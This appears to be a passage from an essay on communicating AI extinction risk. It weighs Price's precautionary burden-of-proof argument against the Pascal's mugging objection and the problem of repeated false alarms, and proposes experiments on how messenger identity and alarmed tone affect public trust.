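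Price points out that institutions already set the burden of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because sending a real case home could be fatal. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting the innocent is worse. Wrongly dismissing the danger of AI could kill eight billion people, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species.

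Price's example of a warning that managers dismissed is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, a NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and seven people died the next day. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100. He concludes that disliking a message is a poor reason to distrust the messenger.

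A simple formula shows the force of the argument and its weakness. If a precaution would prevent a disaster, it is worth taking when

probability of the disaster > cost of the precaution / harm from the disaster.

Suppose a precaution does as much harm as the loss of 100 lives but would save eight billion people if a disaster were coming. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 100 / 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 80 million. But by the same reasoning, you should give your wallet to a stranger who threatens to kill a trillion people by magic, because the chance that he is telling the truth is not quite zero. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

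Price replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer to the Pascal's mugging objection, but it makes the argument depend on trusting the experts' estimates, which many critics refuse to do. Price advises listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are", and admits that major figures in AI stand on both sides.

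I think a more serious difficulty is that precautions can also carry a small chance of enormous harm. Pausing AI development in one country might let a more reckless one take the lead, or delay a drug that would have stopped a pandemic. If the bar is low for those dangers too, the principle gives no way to choose between them. This objection bears on measures that require large sacrifices, such as a pause. It does little against the modest conclusion that extinction deserves public attention, because attention requires little sacrifice.

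Even so, Price's argument does not show that frightening people is constructive, and the editorial was partly about that. A public that followed his principle would also hear many warnings that came to nothing. If scientists warned of 20 unrelated catastrophes, each with a 1% chance of happening within ten years, the chance that none of them would happen is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

All 20 warnings could be justified even though, most of the time, all of them would look like false alarms ten years later. Anyone who sets a low bar for warning of danger therefore has a special reason to state the odds and avoid sounding certain.

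### The same warning from different people

If trust in the source matters so much, the same warning should have different effects when it comes from different speakers. Very few researchers seem to have tested this with AI in 2025 or 2026. In the environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, citing scientists rather than the news media made almost no difference. They cite a 2019 study by Hafner and colleagues on home heating, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness were equally effective, while the content of the message mattered a great deal.

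Neither experiment was about catastrophe, and people have little reason to suspect an ulterior motive behind heating advice. A better test would attribute the same warning about losing control of AI to a chief executive, an employee who has resigned, a university scientist or a general. Each speaker could also give a reassuring message, to show whether people who distrust an executive's warning also distrust reassurance from an executive.

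Some people who work on AI risk suspect that the public is put off because most of the messengers are white men from the technology world. The simplest version of this idea predicts that women would be less worried than men, but in the survey by Bullock and colleagues, women were more likely to support both a slowdown and bans. Women may have other reasons for that support, though, and could still find a warning more convincing from another woman.

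Almost no research has measured trust after repeated warnings about AI. Experiments usually test one message in one sitting, and polls ask about trust in companies or governments in general. To test whether repeated alarm reduces trust in a speaker, researchers could send 1,000 people a message about AI every month for a year. Half would get the messages in an alarmed tone, and the rest would get the same facts in a calm tone. Midway through, everyone would learn that one of the speaker's predictions had failed. If all 500 people in each group stayed to the end, the study could reliably detect a difference in trust of about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly half the effect that Batteux and colleagues found.
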